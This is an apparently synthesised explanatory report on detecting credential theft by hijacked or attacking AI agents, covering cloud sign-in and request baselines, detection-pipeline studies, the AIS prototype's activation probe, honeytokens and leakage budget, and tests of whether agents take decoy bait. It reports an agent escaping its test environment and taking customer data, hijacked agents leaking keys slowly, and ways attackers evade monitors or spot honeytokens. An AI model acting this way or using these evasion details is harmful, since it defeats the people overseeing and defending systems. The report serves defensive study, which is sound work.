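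Microsoft can also compare tenants. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, one network address signed in to several organisations with valid application credentials. Each victim could see a new address for one application, while Microsoft could see the same address using applications from several, possibly unrelated, organisations. Grouping events by address would bring the evidence together here, although it would have split up the evidence at Hugging Face. It could also flag a legitimate service provider that manages many customers from one office.

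### How GuardDuty differs

Amazon's GuardDuty monitors AWS accounts for threats and focuses more on what an identity does after signing in. One of its findings, `CredentialAccess:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior`, covers unusual requests that can return credentials, including `GetSecretValue`, which reads a secret from AWS Secrets Manager. According to AWS, the finding uses a machine-learning model that takes into account which identity made the request, where it came from and which operation it requested.

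The services run on different clouds, so a customer can't simply choose the better one for a given vault. Comparing them does show what each type of baseline can detect:

| Theft | Baseline of sign-ins, as in Entra | Baseline of requests, as in GuardDuty |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a stolen credential from a new network | Unfamiliar network | Unusual location |
| A hijacked agent reads a secret for the first time, from its usual machine | Only if the secret store is a new resource for it | Unusual request for this identity |
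| A hijacked agent that reads secrets every day takes one more | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

A request baseline is better for the hijacked agent in the second row, because the agent doesn't need to sign in differently. Neither helps much with the last row, where only the name of the secret is new. Detecting that theft requires a rule about pairs of identity and secret, or a count of reads over a long period.

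### Applications with no recent history

The service takes at least two days to learn a new application's baseline, but the application's secret can leak on the day somebody creates it. The service then has nothing to compare the theft with, and it may learn the thief's network as normal.

Agents can find such a secret quickly. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository and gave it to a version of ARTEX without a secret scanner. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. A developer had removed one AWS key in the commit (saved change) after the one that added it, but the agent recovered the key from the project's history. The model then declined to use what it had found, so the test measures only discovery. GitGuardian sells tools for finding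 leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the result.

Old applications may lack a recent history for the opposite reason. Among secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it tested them again in January 2026. Some of them presumably belong to applications that nobody uses any more. That makes detection easier, because a forgotten application should not sign in at all:

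```
on each sign-in by application a:
    if a has signed in before, but not in the last 90 days:  alert
```

The rule needs the date of each application's last sign-in. If the ordinary logs cover only a month, the defender must keep these dates for longer. The rule would catch a thief who tries a four-year-old secret from an abandoned project, but it would also raise a false alarm when the program that prepares the annual accounts signs in.

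### When the alert comes after the theft

People usually add much more delay than the few minutes between runs of a detection rule. In November 2026, the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment and taken customer data from an internal sales application. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the unauthorised requests, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The same article mentions a case from Google in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes.

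A program could disable an identity as soon as an alert fires, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what share of the alerts are real thefts. If one in 100 is, the program interrupts 99 legitimate services for every thief it stops. A company might accept that for a rarely used administrator account, but not for the service that takes customers' payments.

Disabling the stolen identity may also come too late to remove the intruder. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes attackers who took over application identities connected to ConnectWise, a software supplier, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer tenants. Microsoft found that somebody had added credentials or changed permissions in some of the tenants. ConnectWise could disable its own connections but could not check every customer's tenant for such changes. A thief who adds a second credential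 on the first day can return with it months later, and Entra would record a valid sign-in by an identity the customer trusts.

Defenders therefore need the logs even after they have closed the original route. Soha reports that the FBI advises organisations to preserve sign-in logs and other evidence before they revoke credentials, without delaying urgent containment. Searches for activity related to ConnectWise should go back at least to 1 October.

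### An attacker inside the victim's own cloud

Source addresses were useful evidence in the five-minute theft because the intruder presumably came from outside. They would not have helped against the attacker Google described in September 2026, who worked from inside a victim's cloud. Biometric Update calls that attacker's software a multi-agent framework that automated vulnerability scanning and credential harvesting.

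Requests sent this way may not stand out against a baseline of addresses, countries and hosting companies. GuardDuty has a separate finding for credentials that belong to one of the customer's virtual machines but are used from another AWS account. An attacker who uses the credentials on the original machine would not trigger it.

The identity's behaviour can still give the theft away. A web server that starts reading database passwords is unusual, whatever address it uses. In Google's case, the number of reads would also have revealed the theft, because the attacker took thousands of credentials in under six hours, and even 2,000 would mean more than 330 an hour. At two reads a day, the count would take months to stand out, and the attacker's address would not shorten that time. A defender who relies mainly on location is therefore most exposed to a slow thief who is already inside.

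### The case for prevention first

There is a strong case for putting prevention before detection, because prevention needs no access history and doesn't depend on how quickly an analyst reads an alert. In the five-minute theft, even a detector that fired at the first sign-in would have left less than five minutes to respond. The sign-in would not have happened if the GitHub repository had contained no working secret.

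In many cases, Azure applications can already use managed identities to prove who they are without a credential stored in their code. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends this approach. It seems the best protection against the ARTEX campaign because developers have no secret to publish accidentally, though it works only for services that support managed identities.

When a secret is unavoidable, limiting its lifetime reduces the risk. A 90-day maximum would have disabled all the 2022 secrets in GitGuardian's test long before January 2026. Shorter lifetimes are better, but even a one-hour token lasts twelve times as long as this agent needed. Someone searching old code would find the token expired, but a thief who took it soon after it was issued could still use it.

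Narrow permissions limit the loss when a credential leaks. If the stolen credential gives access to only 3 of the vault's 400 profiles, the thief can read only those 3, at any speed and whether or not an alert fires. Storm-3168's service principals had broad roles, which allowed one of them to delete most of the storage accounts it targeted. Locks on some resources blocked other deletions even though the identity was valid, and they did not depend on detecting the attack.

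A broker, such as METR's Middleman, goes further by never giving the agent the secret, so the agent can't print it into its transcript or send it to an attacker. But the broker then holds many credentials, which makes it the most valuable target.

Automatic rotation, the regular replacement of secrets, limits the damage from unnoticed leaks and allows a quick response to known ones. If a company replaces leaked secrets only in a weekly maintenance window, the average wait is 3.5 days, about 1,000 times as long as the agent took. GitGuardian advises companies to find out which applications depend on a secret before replacing it, since an unprepared replacement can cause an outage. It also advises them to check afterwards for new keys, accounts and roles, because replacing the secret doesn't remove what an intruder has added.

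### What an authorised agent can still do

None of these measures stops an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. If a web page hijacks a deployment agent that has a managed identity, short-lived tokens and permission to read 30 secrets, the agent still signs in correctly and can still read all 30. A broker would prevent it from copying the passwords, but would still carry out any customer database export the agent is allowed to request. One small export a day might look like the agent's normal work.

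Limiting permissions to what each task needs would reduce this problem, but someone has to know those needs in advance. General coding agents are useful partly because their owners don't have to plan every step. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops and asks for more, and a busy developer may grant them permanently.

The better argument for prevention may be that it makes the remaining thefts easier to detect. Suppose the 40 daily reads in the vault example all come from one identity, and the company replaces it with ten identities for ten tasks, each making four reads a day. A thief who controls one of them and adds two reads a day is now hidden among 4 normal daily reads instead of 40. By the earlier formula, the time needed for a 50% chance of detection falls from 95 days to about 10. The minimum baseline is also ten times shorter. However, the company now has ten counts to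 check, so it gets more false positives unless it raises the limit a little.

Narrow permissions also make some attempts easier to detect. When an agent with access to 30 secrets requests another, the vault denies the request and logs the denial. If the agent had access to all 400 secrets, the same request would succeed and look like ordinary work.

A broker can also log each use of a credential, whereas a secret store's log records only that the credential was read. Every use passes through the broker, so it can record the agent, the task, the destination and the amount of data the destination returned. The hijacked deployment agent's daily export would then appear as a series of access events, but a defender would still need a baseline to tell them from legitimate exports.

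## Eleven detection pipelines tested against a daily limit on false alarms

A broker that records every use of a credential gives a defender more evidence of theft, but also many more legitimate events that could trigger false alarms. Suppose a company logs a million events a day, and ten of them belong to a theft. If its detector flags 99% of the theft events and 0.1% of the others, it raises about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 84 hours to review one day's alerts.

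Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traced this problem to the base rate, the share of events that are attacks. If *p* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the share of legitimate events that the detector flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *pR*/(*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

In the example, *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *R* is 0.99:

| *F* | False positives a day | Share of alerts that are real |
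|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Recall matters much less than *F*. Cutting recall from 99% to 70% lowers the precision in the bottom row only from 50% to 41%. Axelsson's example, with 20 intrusion records among a million, required a similar false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Even 50% precision may be too low, because research on plant operators suggests that people largely stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

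Slower theft lowers the share of alerts that are correct. With two theft events a day instead of ten, a detector that raises ten false positives a day is right in about one alert out of six.

Judging identities instead of events reduces false alarms. If the million events come from 1,000 identities and a thief controls one of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm a day instead of 1,000. But the detector must then combine about 1,000 events into one score for each identity, which is harder than flagging single events.

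A defender can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Fusion, another alternative to acting on each signal separately, combines several weak signals before raising an alert.

### A simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measures how much fusion helps under a limit of ten false positives a day. It is a preprint by one author, who simulated the company, wrote the attacks and had earlier proposed the architecture being tested. The code and results are public, so others can check them.

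The simulated company has 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. Its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator includes 26 types of attack. In one, a service opens credential files outside its sandbox. In others, somebody uses an account from an unknown device, or a service reads whole tables of user data. None involves an AI agent, but several misuse a service's identity, as a hijacked agent would. The simulator also adds legitimate activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups, emergency repairs and the launch of a new service.

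Canale generated ten versions of this company, each with different people, schedules and attacks. Each run lasted 36 hours. The detectors spent the first 12 hours learning, and only the remaining 24 counted towards the results. Each run had about 36 attacks. The logs were complete and contained everything needed to link a device to its owner or a job to its service. Few real companies have logs this good, so the successes are best-case results.

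The study compares eleven families of pipeline. Seven produce signals:

- signatures, which match single events against known bad patterns
- correlation rules, which add context such as who is on call
- behaviour baselines
- an outlier detector for each hour of activity
- a model of the usual order of events
- a classifier for new programs
- a neural network that predicts which accounts, services and machines will interact

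Two families fuse signals into alerts, and the last two pass alerts to a language model.

### Recall within ten false positives a day

A detector can reach any recall if nobody limits its false positives. Canale therefore compares detectors at the same alert budget, the number of false positives a day that analysts can afford to read:

```
sort all alerts from the highest score to the lowest
read down the list until false positives exceed 10 a day
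result = attacks found by then / all attacks
```

The main results are averages over the ten runs:

| Pipeline | False positives a day without the limit | Recall without the limit | Recall within ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Model of event order | 14,000 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Simple fusion | 290 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Graph fusion | 688 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
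| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Tuned correlation rules | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Tuned rarity-weighted fusion | 11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Signatures have the highest recall when false alarms are unlimited, but they detect no attacks within the daily limit. Behaviour baselines detect more than half of the attacks without the limit and only 7% with it. A new application or an unusual hour is often a sign of attack, but legitimate users produce the same signs too often.

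Tuning makes a large difference. During the 12 hours of learning, the tuned versions record which rules fire on which identities during harmless activity, then ignore those combinations. This alone raises the correlation rules from 0 to 0.52, slightly above untuned rarity-weighted fusion. Tuned fusion outperforms tuned rules by 11 to 19 percentage points, a useful gain but much smaller than the gain over untuned rules. In a real company, the ignored combinations could include a theft already in progress, which is a risk with any baseline.

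### How weak signals add up

Fusion keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for each identity. When a signal with weight *w* arrives, the score changes by a formula called noisy-OR:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

The formula treats *w* as the chance that this signal alone indicates an attack. The product is then the chance that all the signals so far are innocent, provided they are independent.

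Rarity weighting sets *w* according to how often a rule fires. If *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is the number of times its rule fires a day, then

*w* = *s*/(1 + *f*/10).

Suppose an agent's credential appears at a new network address and then reads a secret it has never read before. Both signals have *s* = 0.8. The address rule fires 5 times a day, so its weight is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. The secret rule fires 10 times a day, so its weight is 0.8/2, or 0.40. Together they bring the risk to 1 − 0.47 × 0.60, or 0.72. The system raises an alert for this credential because the risk is at least 0.7 and either two different signals contribute to it or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

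If each rule had fired 70 times a day, both weights would be 0.1 and the combined risk only 0.19. Simple fusion in Canale's tests also discounts frequent rules, but it divides by 1 + log(1 + *f*). A rule that fires 5 times a day therefore counts about twice as much as one that fires 70 times, compared with five times as much under the steeper discount. The steeper discount cut false positives from 290 to 30 a day without reducing recall. Adding the scores instead of combining them with noisy-OR reached a recall of only 0.02 within the daily limit on false alarms.

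The discount also creates a weakness, because legitimate changes can make a useful signal common. In a separate test with malicious new programs, fusion detected 70% of the attacks when staff installed no other new software, but only 5% when there were 300 harmless new programs a day. A company whose coding agents install tools all day could have the same problem with novelty signals for new processes.

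Growth has a similar effect. If a company becomes ten times as large and the address rule fires 50 times a day instead of 5, the rule's weight falls from 0.53 to 0.13. Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten and found that rarity-weighted fusion still produced only 34 false positives a day. But the recall of one tuned pipeline, which combined such fusion with direct alerts for severe events, fell from 0.62 to 0.32 under the same daily limit on false alarms. A growing company may therefore see a steady number of alerts and not realise that it is missing more attacks.

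### Sharing risk between linked identities

An attacker who moves from a laptop to a production session and then to a service may leave only one weak signal on each. Graph fusion combines such signals by linking identities that appear together in events. A signal adds its full weight to its own identity and 40% of that weight to each neighbour, except through hubs with more than 150 neighbours.

Suppose a device, a session and a service are all linked to one another, and each has one signal of weight 0.6. None reaches the threshold of 0.7 on its own. With sharing, each also receives 0.24 from each of the other two, which raises its risk to 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.77, so all three trigger an alert.

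Canale measured the value of the links by removing only the sharing and keeping the tuned signals. Among 121 attacks that crossed several layers of the system, recall within ten false positives a day was 0.81 with sharing and 0.62 without. Among 238 attacks confined to one layer, it was 0.66 with sharing and 0.63 without. The Hugging Face agents, which went from one stolen credential to the next, resemble the first group. A thief who reads one extra secret a day from a single store belongs to the second group, where sharing improved recall only slightly.

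The links depend on records of who owns what. When Canale removed the device inventory, a person and their laptop became two identities, with the evidence split between them. Recall hardly changed, but rarity-weighted fusion produced 51 false positives a day instead of 31. For AI agents, the equivalent of the inventory would be a register that links each agent to its owner, service accounts and machines.

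### What ten false positives a day mean for analysts

For the recall figures, the scoring program used the correct answers to find the best cut-off for each run, whereas a defender has to choose one in advance. In a stricter test, Canale chose the cut-off using three runs and applied it to the other seven. Tuned graph fusion kept its recall of 0.71, but its false positives averaged 10.9 a day and exceeded ten in three of the seven runs. With a cut-off chosen this way, the daily limit is only an estimate, and false positives will exceed it on some days.

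Analysts also have to review true positives. Graph fusion spreads risk across identities, so a single attack can raise alerts on several of them. At the fixed cut-off, analysts would have opened about 102 files a day, each containing one identity's alerts from 24 hours. Fewer than seven of those contained no attack. A team that could open only the ten highest-scoring files each day would have found 46% of the attacks with graph fusion and 25% with tuned rules.

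The share of harmless files is small because attacks are unrealistically frequent, at about 35 a day in a company of 200 people. At one attack a month, ten false positives a day would mean about 300 for each attack. Recall could be the same, but an analyst would have to review far more false alarms for each real attack, which is Axelsson's point about the base rate.

Canale also tried model triage, the method Hugging Face used. The model removed about 90% of false positives, but it also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks. In a pipeline that sent high-risk alerts directly to analysts, the model lost none of the detected attacks in three runs and four in three further runs.

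### Reading volumes and the hour of day

Tuned graph fusion missed every theft in one group. The thief in these attacks read whole tables from one database, scanned a table in another, or copied unusually large amounts of data between sites. Each attack left evidence in only one log, and no detector had a baseline for volumes in those logs. The ten runs contained 39 such cases, and no pipeline that worked within an alert budget found any of them.

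Canale then added a baseline for the number of rows that each identity read from each table, and another for the data copied between sites. One version compared each amount with earlier amounts at the same hour of day. A simpler version compared it with all hours. Both ran inside the recommended pipeline, which uses tuned graph fusion:

| Type of theft | Cases | Found using the hour of day | Found using all hours |
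|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk reads from databases | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Copying between sites | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 29 | 24 |

The version that used the hour added no false positives, compared with 0.8 a day for the version that ignored it. Nightly backups triggered every false alert from the second version's volume rules.

Backups also explain why the copying went undetected. Between 01:00 and 04:30, they raise traffic between sites to about 30 times its daytime level. If the normal amount is 1 gigabyte by day and 30 at night, a theft of 5 gigabytes at noon is five times the normal amount for that hour. But a single baseline for all hours includes everything from 1 to 30 gigabytes in its normal range, so the theft falls within it.

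For databases, accounting for the hour of day made no difference to the number of thefts found, possibly because the runs lasted only 36 hours. The hourly method uses earlier values from the same hour only when it has at least five, and a 36-hour run includes each hour of the day at most twice. The database baselines therefore probably used the method's substitutes, which include the identity's other hours and its reads of other tables.

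A credential store can have the same problem. If a maintenance agent reads all 400 profiles at 2 a.m. to replace old passwords, a baseline for the whole day will be too wide to reveal 50 extra reads at noon. Separate hourly baselines would reveal them, but a month of logs supplies only 30 values for each hour. Canale wrote these baselines after noticing the missed thefts, so the result of 29 of 39 measures how well a targeted repair worked. All the thefts involved large volumes, so the result doesn't show whether the same baselines would find someone who takes a few rows at a time.

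### The cost of a long memory

The most important result for slow theft is about how long a detector should keep evidence. In Canale's standard version, an identity's risk halves every six hours, so a signal that raised the risk by 0.5 contributes only about 0.03 a day later. This works for detecting an intruder who moves through a network in an afternoon, but not a thief who causes one weak signal a day.

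Canale tested half-lives from 1 to 24 hours on three runs as a possible remedy, but longer values made detection worse. False positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Raising the alert threshold could not correct this, because recall within ten false positives a day also fell, from 0.56 to 0.33. The longer memory accumulated harmless signals faster than evidence of attacks.

Even 24 hours is short for this kind of thief. By the noisy-OR formula, one signal a day eventually produces these peaks in risk:

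| Half-life of risk | Peak with a daily signal of weight 0.5 | Peak with a daily signal of weight 0.1 | False positives a day in Canale's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.10 | 9.7 |
| 6 hours | 0.52 | 0.11 | About 30 |
| 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.18 | 120 |
| 7 days | 0.91 | 0.54 | Not tested |
| 30 days | 0.98 | 0.83 | Not tested |

With a half-life of 24 hours, neither thief reaches the threshold of 0.7, even though the defender accepts 120 false positives a day. With a half-life of 30 days, the weaker signal would cross the threshold on the fifteenth day, but so would a legitimate service that produces one equally weak signal a day, and there may be many such services. In a similar two-day test, the detectors produced about 4,700 signals a day for a company with 732 people, devices, services and machines.

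The formula cannot allow for a normal number of signals, so every signal raises the risk and only time lowers it. CUSUM subtracts the normal count each day, so it can add up evidence for months. Consistent with this, Canale recommends a separate detector with a longer horizon for slow attacks. The study does not build that detector, so its false positives and detection delay are unknown.

This result is limited by the 36-hour runs, in which attacks lasted only a day or so and a long memory had little chance to help. A thief active for three weeks might leave enough extra evidence to justify some of the extra false positives. The estimate of 120 false positives a day may also be too low for a system that runs continuously, because with a 24-hour half-life, the harmless background risk would have averaged only about half its eventual level during the scored part of the run.

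One experiment came closer to slow theft by giving a person or service three faint signals a few hours apart. Rarity-weighted fusion found 70% of these groups with about 30 false positives a day, while signatures found 25%. That result depends on the short spacing, because three signals of weight 0.4 raise the risk to 0.78 if they arrive together, but only to 0.64 if they are three hours apart and 0.42 if they are a day apart. No run tested a theft that lasted for weeks, though Canale ran one simulation for 30 days to measure the size and speed of the graph.

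### Attacks that nobody tuned for

Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before fixing the rules and added the other 10 afterwards. The results show how much a detector's recall depends on which attacks its designer had in mind:

| Pipeline | Recall on the 16 original types | Recall on the 10 later types |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Tuned rarity-weighted fusion | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Tuned graph fusion | 0.97 | 0.30 |

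Some of the drop may be because the later attacks were harder to detect. The ten later types include all three bulk thefts that had no suitable baseline, and three others that only the model of event order usually caught. Even so, a company buying a detector should probably expect detection rates for new attacks to be similar to those in the right-hand column. Neither group includes credential theft spread over weeks, so these rates don't estimate how often the pipelines would catch it.

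### The Los Alamos and CERT logs

Detection was much harder in real logs than in the simulation. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published 58 days of authentication records containing 1.05 billion events. The records label logins by a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission. After a seven-day learning period, Canale's pipelines had 169 red-team cases to find.

Behaviour baselines found 37% of the cases but produced 32,000 false positives a day. Most attacks looked like a user's first login to a particular machine, which legitimate users did constantly. Weighting signals by rarity did not help, because a rule with *s* = 0.8 that fires 32,000 times a day has a weight of 0.00025, so one account would need about 4,800 such signals to reach a risk of 0.7. Fusion raised about three alerts a day, all false.

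The only success within the budget came when Canale added the neural network's predictions to rarity-weighted fusion. This combination produced one correct alert, with evidence covering 19 of the 169 cases, and 7.5 false positives a day. The Los Alamos data had only one type of log and no inventory linking users to machines, so fusion had little to combine. A company with only its credential store's access log has much the same problem.

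The CERT r4.2 dataset contains several kinds of log covering about 1,000 employees and 70 insider attacks over 17 months. The data is synthetic, but other researchers created it, so it is a useful check on Canale's simulator. Behaviour baselines found 89% of the attackers, with 291 false positives a day. Graph fusion found 47% with 5.4 false positives a day, and simple fusion found 46% with 1.5 a day.

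With a limit of ten false positives a day, however, the plain baselines had the highest recall, 0.53. Rarity-weighted fusion reached 0.30, down from 0.49 in the simulated company. Part of the baselines' improvement from 0.07 may come from having 30 days to learn instead of 12 hours, but the data and attacks also differed. Fusion may have lost evidence from insiders who worked slowly, but the study did not test this. A defender with months of logs should therefore try plain baselines at the chosen false-positive limit before assuming fusion will do better.

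## Planted credentials and running totals in the AIS prototype

The pipelines in Canale's tests read logs of logins, programs and data transfers. Those logs would show little if a hijacked agent read a key it was allowed to use, then revealed it to an outsider one character at a time. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a prototype called the Agentic Immune System (AIS) that looks for such leaks in the agent's answers and in its language model's internal activity.

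### Three monitors

AIS protects an agent that has credentials in its context against prompt injection by an attacker who can see its answers. A turn is one message to the agent and its answer. In outline:

```
before the conversation:  add honeytokens to the context
each turn:
    if the activation probe detects credential access:  stop
    write the answer
    search the answer for honeytokens
    total = total + leakage score of the answer
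    if total >= 10:      block the answer
    else if total >= 9:  remove the parts that leak most
```

The activation probe works before the model generates any text. It measures how far the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, are from a baseline of 500 harmless prompts. In a test on the open model Qwen-7B, the probe ranked an attack above a harmless prompt in 99.8% of pairs, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. It should also work when the agent encodes a key to disguise it, because the probe doesn't depend on the wording of the answer. But Chauhan and Revankar knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and customers of most commercial models can't see activations.

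The honeytokens have to look real, so AIS generates them from statistics on which characters tend to follow each other in real credentials of the same format. The idea of planting fake secrets is much older than language models. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it to Spitzner, who described fake accounts, files, records and credentials, and to Juels and Rivest, who hid decoys among stored passwords.

### A budget of ten bits

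The third monitor, NIMBUS, is the one aimed at slow leaks. It gives each answer a score in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no reply. A small model called a critic compares the answer with the agent's real secrets and with 16 other sets of secrets. If *p* is the probability the critic gives to the real set, the formula in the paper simplifies to

score = log₂(17*p*).

An answer that reveals nothing leaves the critic guessing, so *p* is 1/17 and the score is zero. If the critic is certain, *p* is 1 and the score is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. No single answer can score higher, even if it contains the whole key. With a budget of 10, a steady leak has these results:

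| *p* in each answer | Score per turn | NIMBUS blocks the agent at turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1/17 | 0 | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.09 | 3 |

Like a running sum of reads, the total can reveal theft even when each step looks harmless. It can't catch a thief who gets everything in one or two answers, so AIS relies on the other monitors for those cases.

The running total can fall below zero because the score is negative when the critic ranks a wrong set of secrets above the real one. A long harmless conversation could therefore lower the total and let a thief take more secrets before being detected. Resetting negative totals to zero, as CUSUM does, would prevent this.

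### Fifty synthetic conversations

Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each, with attempts to leak a small part of a secret in four to eight turns. NIMBUS detected 90% of these conversations, on average at turn 9. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, detected 12%. Honeytokens alone detected 6%, probably because a fragment of a fake key doesn't match the whole key. A plain text search detected none.

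The gap is large, but the test favoured NIMBUS. The leaks were small by design, so a classifier with no memory was bound to do badly. Even if real attacks resemble these, 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79% to 96%. In the conversations NIMBUS missed, the leaks mostly came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the threshold.

NIMBUS didn't block anything wrongly, but all 50 conversations contained an attack, so the test didn't measure how the total changes over a long, entirely harmless conversation.

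In a separate test of single-turn attacks, the full prototype caught 94% with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, while the search for honeytokens alone caught 30% with no false positives. At 1,000 harmless turns a day, a 1.8% rate would mean 18 false positives, above the daily limit of ten in Canale's tests.

### The odds of avoiding a honeytoken

Let *m* be the number of real credentials a thief can see, *k* the number of honeytokens and *β* the chance that the detector misses a honeytoken when it leaks. For a thief who takes one credential at random, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as

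*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

With 10 real credentials, 5 honeytokens and the 1% miss rate they measured, that is 33%.

The odds get much worse for a thief who takes more. Suppose the detector never misses. There are 3,003 ways to choose 5 credentials from 15, and only 252 of them include no honeytoken. A thief who takes five at random therefore avoids every honeytoken with a probability of 252/3,003, or about 8%:

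| Credentials taken | Chance of avoiding every honeytoken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.7% |

This calculation doesn't depend on time, so the odds are the same whether the thief takes five credentials in a second or one a year.

Honeytokens would also help with the hardest case in the vault example, the thief who reads each of the 400 profiles once. If the thief reads them in random order and every read of a honeytoken raises an alert, the average number of real credentials lost before the first alert is *m*/(*k* + 1):

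| Honeytokens in the vault | Real credentials lost on average | Days until the alert, at two reads a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 39 | 10 | 5.5 |

CUSUM took about 61 days to catch this thief, who had taken 122 credentials by then. Three honeytokens do slightly better than CUSUM on average, and nineteen do far better. With three, though, the thief still has about a one in eight chance of taking more than 200 credentials before being caught.

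### When the odds don't apply

All of this assumes that the thief can't tell which credentials are real. A hijacked agent often can tell, for example because it used the deployment key that morning or because the project's instructions name it. Chauhan and Revankar accept that the factor *k*/(*m* + *k*) can collapse when such clues exist. In AIS, the software that runs the tools gets real credentials from a separate table, and nothing in the text the model reads labels one as the real database key.

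Attackers can also find clues in the honeytokens themselves. Tracebit, a company that sells honeytokens, warns that an AI attacker can spot one that nobody has accessed for six months. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* reports that researchers have catalogued features that identify tokens from one popular free service.

The odds also favour a thief who needs only one credential. With 19 honeytokens among 400 real profiles, a single random read has less than a 5% chance of hitting a honeytoken. A thief who wants the emergency administrator account isn't choosing at random, so the defender would do better to plant a second account that looks just as valuable.

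The calculation for the vault also depends on a log of reads. A fake AWS key in a text file usually raises an alert only when somebody tries it at AWS, which may be much later or never. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake keys and web addresses. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that thieves tested some of the keys within hours, but that somebody opened certain addresses only months after the only prompt that contained them. The thefts happened on the providers' side, so they are evidence about delays, not about how agents behave.

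In GitGuardian's test, published by Help Net Security, the ARTEX agent found eight credentials, but the model declined to use them. An alert on use would also have missed this agent, whereas an alert on reading would have fired for each of the eight credentials.

### Do agents take the bait?

Early evidence suggested that agents are easy to fool. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested three attack agents with four language models, including GPT-4o. They planted fake passwords, links and warnings in files, web pages and program output. The agents often followed lures that a skilled human would avoid, such as a link whose address contained the words "thisIsATrap".

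Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculated from tests of single lures that five lures would give the defender a better than 90% chance of success against the most resistant model. For most lures, they counted it as a success when the agent copied the bait into its notes, which is a weaker criterion than trying to log in with it.

They also made passwords that show whether a person or a language model stole them. Each contains special characters that a model reads differently from someone copying the text out of an editor, so the two enter different versions at the login page.

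When its instructions described the traps, GPT-4o fell for only 1% of them, down from 84%, but it also treated 94% of harmless data as traps. An attacker who combined several filters could reduce that second figure to 25%, but the agent then fell for 14% of the traps. At that rate, an agent that encountered ten independent traps would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one.

These models are now old, and results from 2026 are more mixed. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human attackers. It concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) summarises this finding as agents acting on traps they say they have recognised.

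Other agents do change course when they suspect a trap. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), four models reached at least one of their goals in 39 of 40 runs in an Amazon cloud account. Tracebit then added a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys, and the same models succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs. Such a report could help defenders protect real credentials, but a believable clue about which credentials are fake could also lead agents away from the honeytokens. *Rouxii* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect of deception depends sharply on whether the attacking agent knows about it.

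Tracebit says more capable models are already harder to deceive. In an earlier test of its decoys with five models, the alerts fired in every case, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Tracebit sells the decoys, so its positive results need independent confirmation more than its warning about capable models does.

Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes one case from outside the laboratory, an attack on a decoy server that Amazon had put on the internet. The attacker took the bait credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions of the server's tools and tested them within ten seconds. Amazon is only moderately confident that the attacker was an autonomous agent. Everything on the server was bait, so the case doesn't show what an agent would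 do if it found a real credential beside a fake one.

### On the path or beside it

Ghifiardi (2026) tested that choice in *Optional Traps*. A small language model attacked a mock service that leaked a real key on a debugging page and had fake credentials and other decoys elsewhere. The model took the real key, exported the protected records in six requests and never touched a decoy. There was only one run for each of two types of decoy, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen.

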